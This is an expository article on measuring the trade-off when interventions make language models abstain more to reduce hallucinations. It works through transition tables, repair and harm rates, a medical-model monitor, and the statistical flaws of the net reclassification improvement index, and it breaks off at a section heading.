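# Net benefit analysis of interventions that make AI models safer but less helpful

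## What a more cautious model gains and loses

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give false answers in fluent, confident prose. Researchers call these answers hallucinations. Developers try to reduce them by adding an instruction to the prompt, training the model further, withholding answers in which the model has low confidence, or having another program check each answer before the user sees it. Each of these is an intervention, a deliberate change to a model or the system around it.

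Interventions that reduce a model's false answers often also make it withhold answers that would have been right. Net benefit analysis, a method from medical statistics, puts both effects on one scale, using the number of correct answers one would give up to avoid one wrong answer. This requires first counting what changed, which published studies do in several incompatible ways.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, November 2026) tests a filter on a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. A small classifier reads the model's internal scores for the first word of its answer, and when it rates the question unanswerable, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above". At the classifier's default setting, the system declined 92% of the unanswerable questions, up from 55% without the filter, but it also lost 298 correct answers on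 the 5,626 answerable questions. Zhang then chose a more permissive threshold that lost correct answers on at most 0.5% of the answerable questions in a separate calibration set. With that threshold, the system declined 74% of the unanswerable questions and lost 8 correct answers. The stricter setting therefore catches roughly 915 more unanswerable questions and loses 290 more correct answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage a made-up answer does, and further testing on images won't settle it.

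### Three outcomes and nine cells

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain. An abstention can be an "I don't know", a refusal, or a hand-over to a human. C, W and A are the shares of all questions with each of these outcomes, so C + W + A = 1.

This scheme suits short factual answers better than long ones. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a survey of 116 works, gives the example of a document that states a location but omits the date the user asked for. A model that gives the location and withholds the date has neither fully answered nor fully abstained. For such answers, an evaluator can count individual claims instead of whole questions and otherwise apply the scheme unchanged.

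To see what an intervention does, the evaluator asks the model the same questions before and after it, then counts the questions for each combination of before and after outcomes. The counts form a three-by-three transition table. Here is one for an invented set of 1,000 questions.

| Before the intervention | Correct after | Wrong after | Abstention after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 10 | 90 | 600 |
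| Wrong | 30 | 150 | 120 | 300 |
| Abstention | 5 | 5 | 90 | 100 |
| Total after | 535 | 165 | 300 | 1,000 |

The top row, for instance, shows the 600 questions that the model at first answered correctly. The model still answers 500 of them correctly, but now gets 10 wrong and abstains on 90.

When only the totals are available, the verdict depends on which score is used. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, falls from 60% to 53.5%, so by that score the intervention did harm. The error rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, falls from 30% to 16.5%, so by that score it did good. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that any single score over all questions must value an abstention relative to correct and wrong answers. Accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, and the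 error rate counts it the same as a correct one. Some studies report accuracy minus error rate, which places an abstention halfway between the two. In this example, that score rises from 30 points to 37.

An evaluator can also score only the answered questions. Accuracy among those rises from 66.7% (600 of 900) to 76.4% (535 of 700), but this measure omits the fall in coverage, the share of questions answered, from 90% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right; another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Across all questions, the first model has a much lower error rate, 0.05% against 8%, but it answers only about 5% correctly, against 72%.

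A lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean that the intervention targets wrong answers well, since withholding answers at random lowers it too. The transition table shows whether it does. In the example, the model abstains on 210 questions it used to answer, 90 of them correctly and 120 incorrectly. Two thirds of the model's original answers were correct, so withholding 210 at random would have removed about 140 correct answers and 70 wrong ones. The intervention does better than that, but 43% of the answers it withholds were correct.

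Real methods vary widely in the share of withheld answers that are wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three sets of factual questions, with every method set to answer the same share of questions. When a filter relied on the raw probabilities the model gave its own words, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. When it relied on how much the meaning varied across repeated answers, the figure was 85%. These percentages also depend on how often each model was wrong overall, so they can be used to compare methods on the same model but not as a general standard.

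### Repaired, silenced or lost

In the example, the intervention reduces the number of wrong answers by 135. The table shows that, of the 300 questions the model originally got wrong, it now answers 30 correctly and abstains on 120. It also gives 15 new wrong answers, 10 to questions it had answered correctly and 5 to questions on which it had abstained. Wrong answers were therefore replaced by abstentions four times as often as by correct answers. A person who gets an abstention instead of a wrong answer avoids being misinformed but still doesn't learn what they wanted to know.

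Very different tables can have the same totals. A pure filter, which can withhold an answer but never change one, would reach 535 correct, 165 wrong and 300 abstentions by withholding 65 correct answers and 135 wrong ones. Clumsy retraining could reach the same totals by losing 200 correct answers and adding 135 new ones elsewhere. If each question stands for one user, the filter leaves 65 people without a correct answer they used to have, the intervention in the example leaves 100, and the retraining leaves 200.

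Which cells can be above zero depends on the type of intervention. A filter that acts after the model has answered can only withhold answers, so the cells for repaired and broken answers are always zero, whereas training can fill all nine cells. Zhang and colleagues examined TruthRL, a training method that rewards a correct answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. They found that it repaired more answers than it broke in all nine of their settings, by an average of 5% of the answered questions. TruthRL was no better than the strongest filter at choosing what to withhold (84% of its abstentions had been wrong answers). Its advantage came from giving better answers, but comparing only error rates would have made this look like better abstention.

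Zhang and colleagues' method of accounting also works on the example. The initial 300 wrong answers, minus 20 net repairs (30 − 10) and 120 silenced errors, leave 160. Their method assumes that the model answers every question at the start. The model in the example initially abstained on some questions, and 5 of those abstentions became wrong answers, which brings the total to 165.

### From negative flips to repair and harm rates

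Counting individual changes grew out of software updates. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when a company replaces an image classifier with a better one. Its example is a photo collection in which the new classifier mislabels pictures that the old one labelled correctly. The paper calls each such error a negative flip, and it calls a mistake that the new classifier corrects a positive flip. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test items.

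That rate can be high even when accuracy does not change. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting values. Both reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the disagreements split evenly, swapping one copy for the other turns 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right. Part of any transition table may therefore be chance. Replacing a much weaker network with a strong one cut the error rate sharply but still turned about 3% of answers from right to wrong.

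*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. It argues that users form expectations about what a model can do, and that an update that breaks a familiar use makes those expectations wrong. It also argues that even a change from one wrong answer to another has a downside, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. The three-outcome table doesn't show such changes, since it counts all 150 questions in its middle cell as unchanged, whatever the model now answers. That loss of detail seems acceptable for a study of false answers.

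Abstention entered this line of work later, when Zhang counted a needless abstention on an answerable question as a negative flip. One method in that comparison, which trains the model to abstain, lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by only 0.37 percentage points, the net result of losing 62 correct answers and gaining 41. An earlier round of training had taught the model to answer 57 more questions correctly, and it still got 40 of those right after the abstention training.

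Huang proposes two rates that measure an intervention's corrections and new errors separately. The repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the intervention makes right, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. The change in accuracy depends on both rates and on how many answers were right at the start, so interventions with equal net gains can have very different repair and harm rates.

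*HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the same two quantities, under the names fix rate and break rate, and one of its tests shows why it helps to measure them separately. A model answered questions about the positions of objects in images. With one generic reasoning prompt for every question, its accuracy dropped from 87.4% to 76.2%, and 15.5% of its correct answers became wrong. When the researchers instead chose each prompt according to the weakness that the answer had shown in earlier probes, accuracy was 87.6% and only 2.7% of the correct answers became wrong. These figures imply that both versions fixed roughly a fifth of the wrong answers, so the generic prompt's lower accuracy came mostly from the correct answers it broke.

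Sometimes an intervention's gains so outnumber its losses that there is no need to weigh them. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) let a stronger model write about 13% of a weak model's mathematical reasoning. Of 400 problems, 152 went from unsolved to solved and 3 from solved to unsolved, where "solved" means that at least one of eight attempts was correct. But this intervention gives the weak model some of the stronger model's competence, and an intervention that works by making a model more cautious has no such source of new correct answers.

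Huang's rates are defined for two outcomes, right and wrong, so a third outcome makes them ambiguous. In the running example, if "wrong" means a false answer, the intervention harms 10 of 600 correct answers, a harm rate of 1.7%. If "wrong" means anything other than correct, it harms 100 of 600, or 16.7%. Both readings are natural. Publishing the whole table removes the ambiguity, and a few studies now publish something close to it. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) includes full tables of the moves between answers and several kinds of refusal for 900 image-question pairs, but they do not separate correct answers from wrong ones.

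### Where the third outcome goes

A medical experiment shows how much a headline figure can depend on how the third outcome is treated. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built at the Chinese company Ant Group. A small network reads the internal state of a medical language model, AntAngelMed, at every step of generation. It estimates whether the text so far makes a statement with clinical consequences, whether the response is heading toward harmful advice, and whether a recognisable error is about to appear or has just appeared. When these scores pass fixed thresholds, the system begins to correct the text.

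For the correction, the developers trained a second version of the model to make typical medical mistakes, such as giving wrong doses or recommending drugs unsuitable for a particular group of patients. At each step, both versions rate the possible next words, and the system marks down those that the mistake-prone version favours. The full intervention runs until a release condition is met. The bounded intervention stops after 64 tokens (words or parts of words). It also marks words down more heavily and chooses from a wider set of candidates.

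Every response, with and without the intervention, received one of three verdicts: ERROR, SAFE or UNCERTAIN. Cui and colleagues reported three rates. "Broad mitigation" is the share of ERROR responses that became SAFE or UNCERTAIN with the intervention. "Strict repair" is the share of ERROR responses that became SAFE. "Safe regression" is the share of SAFE responses that became ERROR or UNCERTAIN. The rows marked "activated" cover only the responses in which the monitor triggered a correction.

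| Intervention and responses covered | Broad mitigation | Strict repair | Safe regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, all responses | 25.03% | 12.58% | 1.84% |
| Full, activated | 30.27% | 15.22% | 6.78% |
| 64 tokens, all responses | 24.30% | 11.72% | 2.53% |
| 64 tokens, activated | 29.39% | 14.17% | 9.32% |

By the broad measure, the full intervention removes a quarter of the errors, but half of that reduction (12.45 of 25.03 points) comes from responses that moved from ERROR to UNCERTAIN. The developers deserve credit for reporting the strict figure as well, since readers could not otherwise calculate this share. UNCERTAIN is a verdict on a response, so it corresponds only loosely to the model declining to answer. A patient might be better off with an uncertain response than with a wrong dose, but it is hard to see why that change should count as much as a correction.

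Safe regression has the opposite problem. It lumps together safe responses that became harmful and those that became merely uncertain, even though becoming harmful is surely worse.

The rates also have different denominators, and Cui and colleagues do not give the counts behind them, so the rates alone do not show whether the intervention repairs more responses than it spoils. If 100 of 1,000 responses were errors at the start and 900 were safe, the full intervention would repair about 13 errors, move 12 more to UNCERTAIN and spoil 17 safe responses. If 500 were errors and 500 were safe, it would repair about 63 errors, move 62 more to UNCERTAIN and spoil 9 safe responses.

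Cui and colleagues stress that the bounded version keeps most of the benefit, and it does keep 93% of the strict repairs. But it also raises safe regression by more than a third, from 1.84% to 2.53%. It saves time: they estimate that it takes about 39 seconds per request, compared with 61 when both versions of the model run throughout and 37 with no intervention.

The case for triggering the correction selectively is stronger. If responses that don't trigger the correction are unchanged, the ratios between the overall and the activated rates imply that the monitor triggered it on about 83% of the responses that would have been errors and 27% of those that would have been safe. Keeping the correction on permanently lowered the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 66.67 to 60.00. The score did not change when the monitor controlled the correction, because it was never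 triggered on those problems.

A broad measure of success overstates the benefits of a second medical system even more than those of the first. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave the language model Qwen 200 diagnostic situations built from 50 synthetic cases. In the simpler condition, Qwen could diagnose or abstain. In the richer one, it could diagnose, ask for one more piece of evidence, or defer to a clinician. Yang and Wu classify 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses in the simpler condition as rescued in the richer one, meaning that Qwen either diagnosed correctly or deferred. Qwen also lost 43 of the simpler condition's 105 correct diagnoses.

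Their other figures show that only one of the 14 rescues was a corrected diagnosis; the other 13 were deferrals. The total number of wrong diagnoses fell only from 32 to 30, because 12 new errors offset most of the rescues. Correct diagnoses fell by 27 overall, with 43 lost and 16 gained, and 15 of those 16 came from cases in which the model had previously abstained. Quoted alone, "14 of 32 rescued" would suggest a much better system. Yang and Wu don't oversell the result. They describe a trade-off between safety and autonomy and say that the richer set of actions did not yield a uniformly better policy.

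Both teams rank the outcomes in the same sensible order, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Yang and Wu explicitly use this ranking to compare matched cases, but warn that it is not a clinically validated measure of value. Under this ranking, withholding 120 wrong answers is good and withholding 90 correct ones is bad. To decide whether to accept the two together, an evaluator must also judge how much each kind of change is worth.

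## Counting net movements: the net reclassification improvement and its flaws

An evaluator who would rather not put a value on each kind of change can instead subtract the share of cases that an update moved in the wrong direction from the share it moved in the right one. Medicine has a well-known index of this kind, the net reclassification improvement (NRI), which could also summarize a transition table. Statisticians have argued about the NRI since 2008, and many of the flaws they found also apply when it is used on language models. It has a further flaw there, because it can show a clear improvement when nobody has changed anything.

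### Crossing a treatment line

Doctors use statistical models to estimate risks, such as a person's risk of developing heart disease within ten years, from facts like age, blood pressure and smoking. When researchers find a new marker, such as a protein in the blood, they add it to the model and check whether the predictions improve. They have usually measured this by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. For any risk cut-off, labeling everyone above it high-risk catches some of the people who will fall ill and wrongly flags some of those who won't. The curve plots the share caught against the share wrongly flagged for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who will fall ill than to a randomly chosen person who won't. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

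Adding a new marker to a reasonably good model hardly changes the AUC. *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* (Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2008), which introduced the NRI, gives two examples from heart research. In one study, a score built from new markers raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.77. In another, family history and a marker of inflammation raised it from 0.805 to 0.808, yet about 30% of the women moved to a different risk category.

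Risk categories matter because doctors act on them. If guidelines recommend a drug above a ten-year risk of 20%, a marker that raises a patient's estimated risk from 18% to 22% changes the treatment, even if it barely changes the patient's rank. The AUC depends only on how patients rank, so it may barely change. The best argument for the NRI is that when a threshold decides who gets treated, a useful marker puts more people on the right side of it.

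Counting how many people change category isn't enough, since some of them move the wrong way. Pencina and colleagues imagine a new model that moves 100 people from the 10–20% category to the category above 20%, and suppose that 25 of them later fall ill. A risk of 25% fits the new category, so the move looks like a success. But it improved the placement of 25 people and worsened that of the 75 who stayed healthy. Their remedy is to look separately at people who had the disease ("events") and people who didn't ("non-events"). Moving up is right for events and moving down is right for non-events:

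NRI = [P(up | event) − P(down | event)] + [P(down | non-event) − P(up | non-event)]

Here P(up | event) is the share of people with events whom the new model puts in a higher category, and the other terms follow the same pattern.

Pencina and colleagues first illustrated the NRI with 3,264 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. They compared a model that left out HDL cholesterol ("good" cholesterol) with one that included it. Adding HDL raised the AUC from 0.762 to 0.774, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.092). They then sorted people into three categories of ten-year risk, which were below 6%, 6–20% and above 20%. Of the 183 people who developed heart disease, 29 moved to a higher category under the new model and 7 moved to a lower one, a net gain of 12.0%. Of the 3,081 who did not, 174 moved down and 173 moved up, so they contributed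 almost nothing to the index. The NRI was 0.121 (p < 0.001). This result agreed with medical practice, since doctors already relied on HDL cholesterol for these predictions, whereas the change in AUC had not shown a clear improvement.

A later extension, the category-free NRI, drops the category boundaries and counts any rise or fall in predicted risk as a move. Researchers adopted the NRI quickly. *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments* (Kerr, Wang and colleagues, 2013) found about 800 papers that mentioned it and cited the original article.

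### What the sum hides

The formula adds a share of the people with events to a share of the people without events. These groups usually differ greatly in size, so the sum is not a share of anything, and it can go as high as 2. Kerr and colleagues illustrate the problem with data on 5,878 people, 209 of whom had a coronary event. The new model added a measure of calcium in the heart's arteries, and the dividing line was a five-year risk of 10%. Among people with events, 49 moved up across the line and 9 moved down, a net gain of 40 people, or 0.191. Among the 5,669 without events, 249 moved up and 93 moved down, a net loss of 156 people, or −0.027. The NRI is a respectable 0.164, although the new model puts 116 more people on the wrong side of the line than the old one did.

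The NRI also doesn't measure how far each person moved. Suppose that people at medium risk get advice on diet and exercise, and people at high risk get the advice and a drug. Moving a future heart patient from high to low risk is then a worse mistake than moving them to medium, as Kerr and colleagues point out, but the NRI counts both as one move down. The category-free version makes this problem worse, because it counts a change of 0.01 percentage points the same as a change of 30. In the calcium data, the new prediction was within one percentage point of the old one for 21% of the people with events and 53% of those without. In a mathematical example, the same marker had a category-free NRI of 0.622 whether the researchers added it to a worthless model or to one with an AUC of 0.99, which it could hardly improve.

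The NRI also depends on the number of risk categories. Steyerberg, Vedder and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Incremental Predictive Value of Markers*, reanalyzed the cholesterol data, keeping only the 20% threshold, the risk above which they considered statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) warranted. The NRI fell from 0.121 to 0.058. We can also use the original counts to calculate the NRI for a single threshold at 6%.

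| Dividing lines | Net events moved up (of 183) | Net non-events moved down (of 3,081) | NRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% only | 11 | −5 | 0.058 |
| 6% only | 11 | 7 | 0.062 |
| 6% and 20% | 22 | 1 | 0.121 |

The NRI for two lines is almost exactly the sum of the NRIs for each line alone. The small difference comes from one healthy person who crossed both lines but counted only once. So a researcher whose marker helps a little everywhere can raise the NRI by drawing more lines. Pencina and colleagues did warn that the result depends on a "somewhat arbitrary choice of categories".

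### Improvement from useless markers

A more serious objection is that a worse model can have a better NRI. Statisticians call a score proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities, and the NRI is not proper. The blog post *Net Reclassification Index* (2015) explains why with a toy rule, and the following example adds numbers to it. Suppose that half of 1,000 people have a true risk of 30%, the other half have a true risk of 10%, and an old model predicts those risks exactly. A new model has no further information but exaggerates the difference, predicting 60% for the first group and 1% for the second. About 200 people will have events, 150 of them from the high-risk half, so three quarters of the events move up and one quarter move down. Of the 800 people without events, 450 move down and 350 move up. The category-free NRI is therefore 0.50 + 0.125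 = 0.625, even though the new model's predictions are badly wrong.

*A Note on the Evaluation of Novel Biomarkers* (Hilden and Gerds, 2014) reports the same weakness in real cancer data and in simulations. In one simulation, the researchers started from the model that had generated the data. No other model can beat it, yet they produced an apparent improvement without adding any information. This cannot happen with the AUC or with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes.

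Ordinary model-fitting can have an effect similar to exaggerating predictions. In *Net Reclassification Index*, Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013) simulated a population of 10,000 people with a baseline risk score and four markers that were pure noise. They fitted two models to 419 randomly chosen people, one with the baseline score alone and one with the four useless markers added, and compared the models on the remaining 9,581. Testing on fresh data is the standard protection against mistaking noise for a pattern, and it worked for the AUC, which fell by 0.012 when the markers were added. But the category-free NRI was 0.129 and a two-category NRI with a line at 1% risk was 0.023, both falsely indicating an improvement with p-values below 0.001. Over 100 repetitions with new random splits, the category-free index showed a statistically significant improvement 62% of the time and the two-category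 index did so 82% of the time, while the AUC never did.

The blog post traces the false improvement to how logistic regression, the usual fitting method, produces probabilities. It adds up the evidence on an unbounded scale and then converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A useless marker shifts people's totals up or down at random. Near the bottom of the probability scale, the conversion shrinks downward shifts and stretches upward ones. To keep the average prediction right, the model lowers most low-risk people's predictions slightly and raises a few by more. Near the top, the pattern is reversed. People who go on to have events start with higher predictions on average, so a larger share of them move up than of people who don't. This looks like a gain because the NRI counts the direction of each move but not its size. When the author replaced logistic regression with a linear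 model, which has no such conversion, the index averaged about zero.

Janes, Li and Pepe (2014), in *Net risk reclassification p values*, repeated this kind of simulation with test sets of 420 or 840 people. The NRI gave a false positive 19% to 34% of the time, against about 5% for a conventional test of whether the markers improve the model's fit. These rates are lower than with 9,581 test subjects, which suggests a systematic error rather than chance, because a larger test set measures a systematic error more precisely and so produces a false positive more often. Janes, Li and Pepe called for an end to publishing p-values for the NRI. Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, proved for one miscalibrated model that adding an uninformative marker gives a positive index.

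The published formula for the index's margin of error is unreliable. A 95% confidence interval should miss the true value 5% of the time. In simulations by Kerr and colleagues, intervals from the formula missed it between 0.8% and 26.6% of the time, depending on the strength of the marker and the component of the index. The formula treats the fitted models as known exactly. The bootstrap, which recalculates the index on many random resamples of the data, can test whether this caused the errors. For the component with the worst result, bootstrap intervals missed 26.8% of the time when the models stayed fixed and 4.9% when the researchers refitted them on each resample. Enserro and Miller's *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* (2025) also concludes that the formula-based intervals work only for strong markers, and recommends a form of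 bootstrap.

### The defenders' reply and the weighted index

People who still use the index say that its critics tested it on poorly calibrated models, meaning models whose predictions don't match the observed frequencies. Leening, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), a group that includes two of the index's inventors, take this position in *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models*. As Enserro and Miller summarise the argument, standard fitting methods automatically make the average prediction match the average outcome, so the example of Hilden and Gerds does not apply.

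This reply covers the toy rule that exaggerates, but not the simulations. A useless marker can produce skewed changes even when the model's average is correct, and a model with the correct average in its training data can still be off in new data. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, sensibly distinguishes two cases. A researcher who wants to know what one marker contributes may recalibrate both models before comparing them. A researcher choosing between two complete models should not recalibrate them first, because calibration is part of what makes one better than the other. Comparing a language model before and after an intervention is a choice between complete systems.

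The defenders have a better case on weights. Leening and Pencina (2018), in *Absolute vs additive net reclassification index*, objected to a proposal to count every correctly and incorrectly moved person equally, arguing that this makes sense only if doctors treat at a risk of exactly 50%. American guidelines recommend considering statins at a ten-year risk of 7.5%, which implies that missing a future patient is 12.3 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily (92.5 divided by 7.5). The ordinary NRI does give rare events more weight, but only by the ratio of non-events to events. Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the performance of prediction models*, observed that this ratio isn't based on clinical consequences. It would change in a healthier population even if the doctors and the drug were the same.

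In 2011 Pencina and two colleagues proposed a weighted NRI, in which the researcher states the weights. Let s₁ be the saving from correctly labelling a future patient high-risk, and s₂ the saving from correctly labelling a healthy person low-risk. Then:

weighted NRI = s₁ × [P(event and up) − P(event and down)] + s₂ × [P(non-event and down) − P(non-event and up)]

Every share is now a share of the whole population, which solves the denominator problem. The result still depends heavily on the weights, because in the calcium data the new model gained 40 people with events and lost 156 people without events.

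| Healthy people wrongly moved up that equal one future patient caught | Source of the rate | Net result, in future patients caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counting everyone equally | 40 − 156 = −116 |
| 9 | The 10% treatment line (90 divided by 10) | 40 − 156/9 = +23 |
| 27 | The ordinary NRI (5,669 divided by 209) | 40 − 156/27 = +34 |

If 10% is the right risk at which to treat, the calcium score helps, and counting everyone equally leads to the wrong conclusion. The ordinary NRI happens to get the direction right, but it overstates the benefit by about half.

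With a single dividing line, weighting fixes the index completely, because the weighted NRI then equals the change in net benefit, the measure that critics such as Kerr and colleagues prefer. They prove this by showing that people whom both models put on the same side of the line cancel out, leaving only those who move. In the cholesterol example with a line at 20%, one unnecessary treatment counts a quarter as much as one patient caught, so the gain is (11 − 0.25 × 5)/3,264, or 0.30%. That equals about three more future patients caught per 1,000 people, with no extra overtreatment, which is much less impressive than "0.121". With three or more categories, the researcher must state a saving for each line and each group, and in 2013 Kerr and colleagues knew of nobody who had done so.

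The weighted version also needs published components, which both critics and defenders of the index ask for. *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* (Pang, Pilkington and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 16 heart-scan studies that used an NRI with categories, and only 5 reported the components.

When no risk threshold for treatment exists, defenders of the net reclassification improvement also propose using the population's average risk as the single threshold. Cook says this version has good statistical properties but doubts that it is useful in the clinic. In a large study of American women, the average ten-year risk was about 3%, and a threshold there would have labelled 28% of the women high-risk.

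### The index on a model's answers

The obvious way to apply the NRI to a language model is to treat the questions it first answered wrongly as the events and those it first answered correctly as the non-events. A question improves if its answer stops being wrong and worsens if its answer stops being correct. In the example from the previous section, 150 of the 300 wrong answers improved (30 became correct and 120 became abstentions), and 100 of the 600 correct answers worsened (10 became wrong and 90 became abstentions). The NRI is therefore 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33.

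For a filter that only withholds answers, the net reclassification improvement is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld. This is a reasonable measure of how well the filter tells wrong answers from correct ones. A system that withholds answers at random scores zero because it removes the same share of both, and so does one that withholds every answer.

A filter can be good at this and still not be worth using, because the index again contains an exchange rate that nobody chose. Each improved wrong answer adds 1 divided by the number of answers that were wrong at first, and each worsened correct answer subtracts 1 divided by the number that were correct at first. One wrong answer therefore counts as much as C/W correct ones, where C and W are the shares of questions first answered correctly and wrongly. The rate is 600/300 = 2 in the example, and it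 rises to 18 on an easier set of questions with 900 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. On a hard set with 300 correct and 600 wrong, it is one half, so a wrong answer counts less than a lost correct one.

Suppose a filter withholds 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. On the easy set, it scores 10/50 − 90/900 = +0.10. On the set from the example, the same 100 withheld answers score 10/300 − 90/600 = −0.12. A false answer may do more harm when it comes from a model that is usually right, because people trust it more. That is a reason to choose a higher weight for wrong answers and state it, but it doesn't justify a weight that rises whenever someone adds easy questions to the test.

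Using rates also lets us calculate the index without knowing how many answers were affected. For Ant Group's medical monitor, the rates of broad mitigation and safe regression give an index of 0.23, whether the monitor improves 25 responses in 1,000 and worsens 17, or improves 125 and worsens 9.

Like the medical index, the index for model answers doesn't account for the size of a move. It gives the same credit for correcting a wrong answer as for withholding it. Of the 0.50 that the example earns for its wrong answers, 0.10 comes from answers that became correct and 0.40 from answers that were withheld. If the intervention had corrected all 150, the index would still be 0.33. Similarly, a correct answer that becomes false lowers the index by the same amount as a correct answer that is withheld. The category-free NRI, which is sensitive to tiny changes, has no counterpart here, because an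 answer can't become slightly more correct when there are only three possible outcomes.

Questions on which the model first abstained belong to neither group, so they don't affect the index. The example has 100 of these, of which 5 became correct and 5 became wrong. If the intervention had instead led the model to answer 90 of them incorrectly, the total number of wrong answers would have been 250 instead of 165, but the index would still have been 0.33. This is a serious gap when judging interventions that change how often a model abstains.

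Yang and Wu's diagnostic experiment shows how misleading the result can be. Its rescued and lost diagnoses give an index of 14/32 − 43/105 = +0.03, a slight improvement, although wrong diagnoses fell by only 2 while correct ones fell by 27.

The index also depends on the number of categories here, because an evaluator can merge two of the three outcomes. If abstentions count as wrong answers, 35 of the 400 questions not answered correctly improved and 100 of the 600 answered correctly worsened, which makes the index −0.08. If only false answers count as failures, 150 of the 300 false answers improved and 15 of the 700 other outcomes worsened, which makes the index +0.48. The same table therefore gives −0.08, +0.33 or +0.48, depending on how the outcomes are grouped.

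### A positive index when nothing has changed

Poor calibration can't inflate this version of the index as it does the medical one, because the evaluator scores answers, not stated probabilities. But the choice of groups introduces another source of false positives. A question goes into the wrong-answer group because the old model happened to answer it wrongly, whereas a patient goes into the event group because of a medical outcome that neither prediction model influenced.

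Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose an evaluator asks an unchanged model the same questions twice. Each question has its own probability p of a correct answer, the model never abstains, and the two runs are independent. A question goes from wrong to correct with probability (1 − p) × p and from correct to wrong with probability p × (1 − p). These probabilities are equal, so over a large set about as many questions flip one way as the other, as they should when the model hasn't changed.

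The index divides these equal numbers by unequal ones. Writing "mean p(1 − p)" for the average over all questions, it comes to:

index = mean p(1 − p)/W − mean p(1 − p)/C = mean p(1 − p) × (1/W − 1/C)

This is above zero for any model that is right more than half the time and whose answers vary on at least one question. For example, if 600 questions have p = 0.9 and 400 have p = 0.2, the model gets 620 right on average, so C = 0.62 and W = 0.38.

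| First run | Correct in second run | Wrong in second run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 502 | 118 | 620 |
| Wrong | 118 | 262 | 380 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The flips cancel exactly, 118 against 118. The index is 118/380 − 118/620 = 0.31 − 0.19 = +0.12, about the value found for HDL cholesterol in the Framingham data. The significance test that Pencina and colleagues published for the NRI gives z = 3.6 here, so an evaluator who relied on it would conclude, with a p-value below 0.001, that the intervention had worked, even though nothing had been changed. The test assumes that an ineffective change has an expected index of zero, which is false for a model that varies randomly.

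The size of this false improvement depends on how the randomness is spread across questions. If the model answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly, no answers flip and the index is zero. At the other extreme, if every question has the same chance of a correct answer, the index equals C − W, which is 0.60 when that chance is 80%. A model that is wrong more often than right shows a false deterioration instead.

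Making the model's word choice deterministic doesn't remove the problem when the intervention involves retraining, because training is also random. Yan and colleagues' two image classifiers are both 78.3% accurate, and each is right on 5.2% of images that the other gets wrong, so replacing one with the other scores 0.052/0.217 − 0.052/0.783 = +0.17. A filter that acts on answers the model has already given avoids the problem because it changes nothing else about those answers. For other interventions, the evaluator would have to run the unchanged model twice to find out how much of the index is spurious.

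Medical statistics has a precedent for this. Researchers sometimes calculate the NRI only for patients whom the old model put at intermediate risk, to see whether a new test helps them. Cook warns that this version can be large and statistically significant even when patients change category at random. In both cases the old model selected the group, so patients in the middle category can only stay there or leave, just as wrong answers can only stay wrong or improve.

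Stating the weights fixes the medical index, but it isn't enough to fix this one. Suppose the evaluator counts each improved wrong answer as 2 and each worsened correct answer as 1, both as shares of all questions. The rerun then scores 2 × 0.118 − 0.118 = +0.118, almost the same false improvement as before. The medical weighted NRI avoids this because moves up and down by future patients have equal and opposite weights, so random moves cancel within the group. With a model's answers, a move from wrong to correct starts in the wrong group, while the reverse move starts in the correct group and has a different weight. For random changes to cancel, going from wrong to correct must gain exactly what going from correct to wrong loses, and the same must hold for moves into and out of abstention. The evaluator can ensure this by giving each of the three outcomes (correct, wrong and abstention)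 one fixed value and scoring every move as the new outcome's value minus the old one's.

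## Net benefit with a stated harm weight

Someone has to choose the fixed value of each outcome. Doctors make an equivalent choice whenever they decide how high a patient's risk must be before they act. Medical statisticians have turned that choice into a formula, which applies to language models with little change.

### A treatment threshold is an exchange rate

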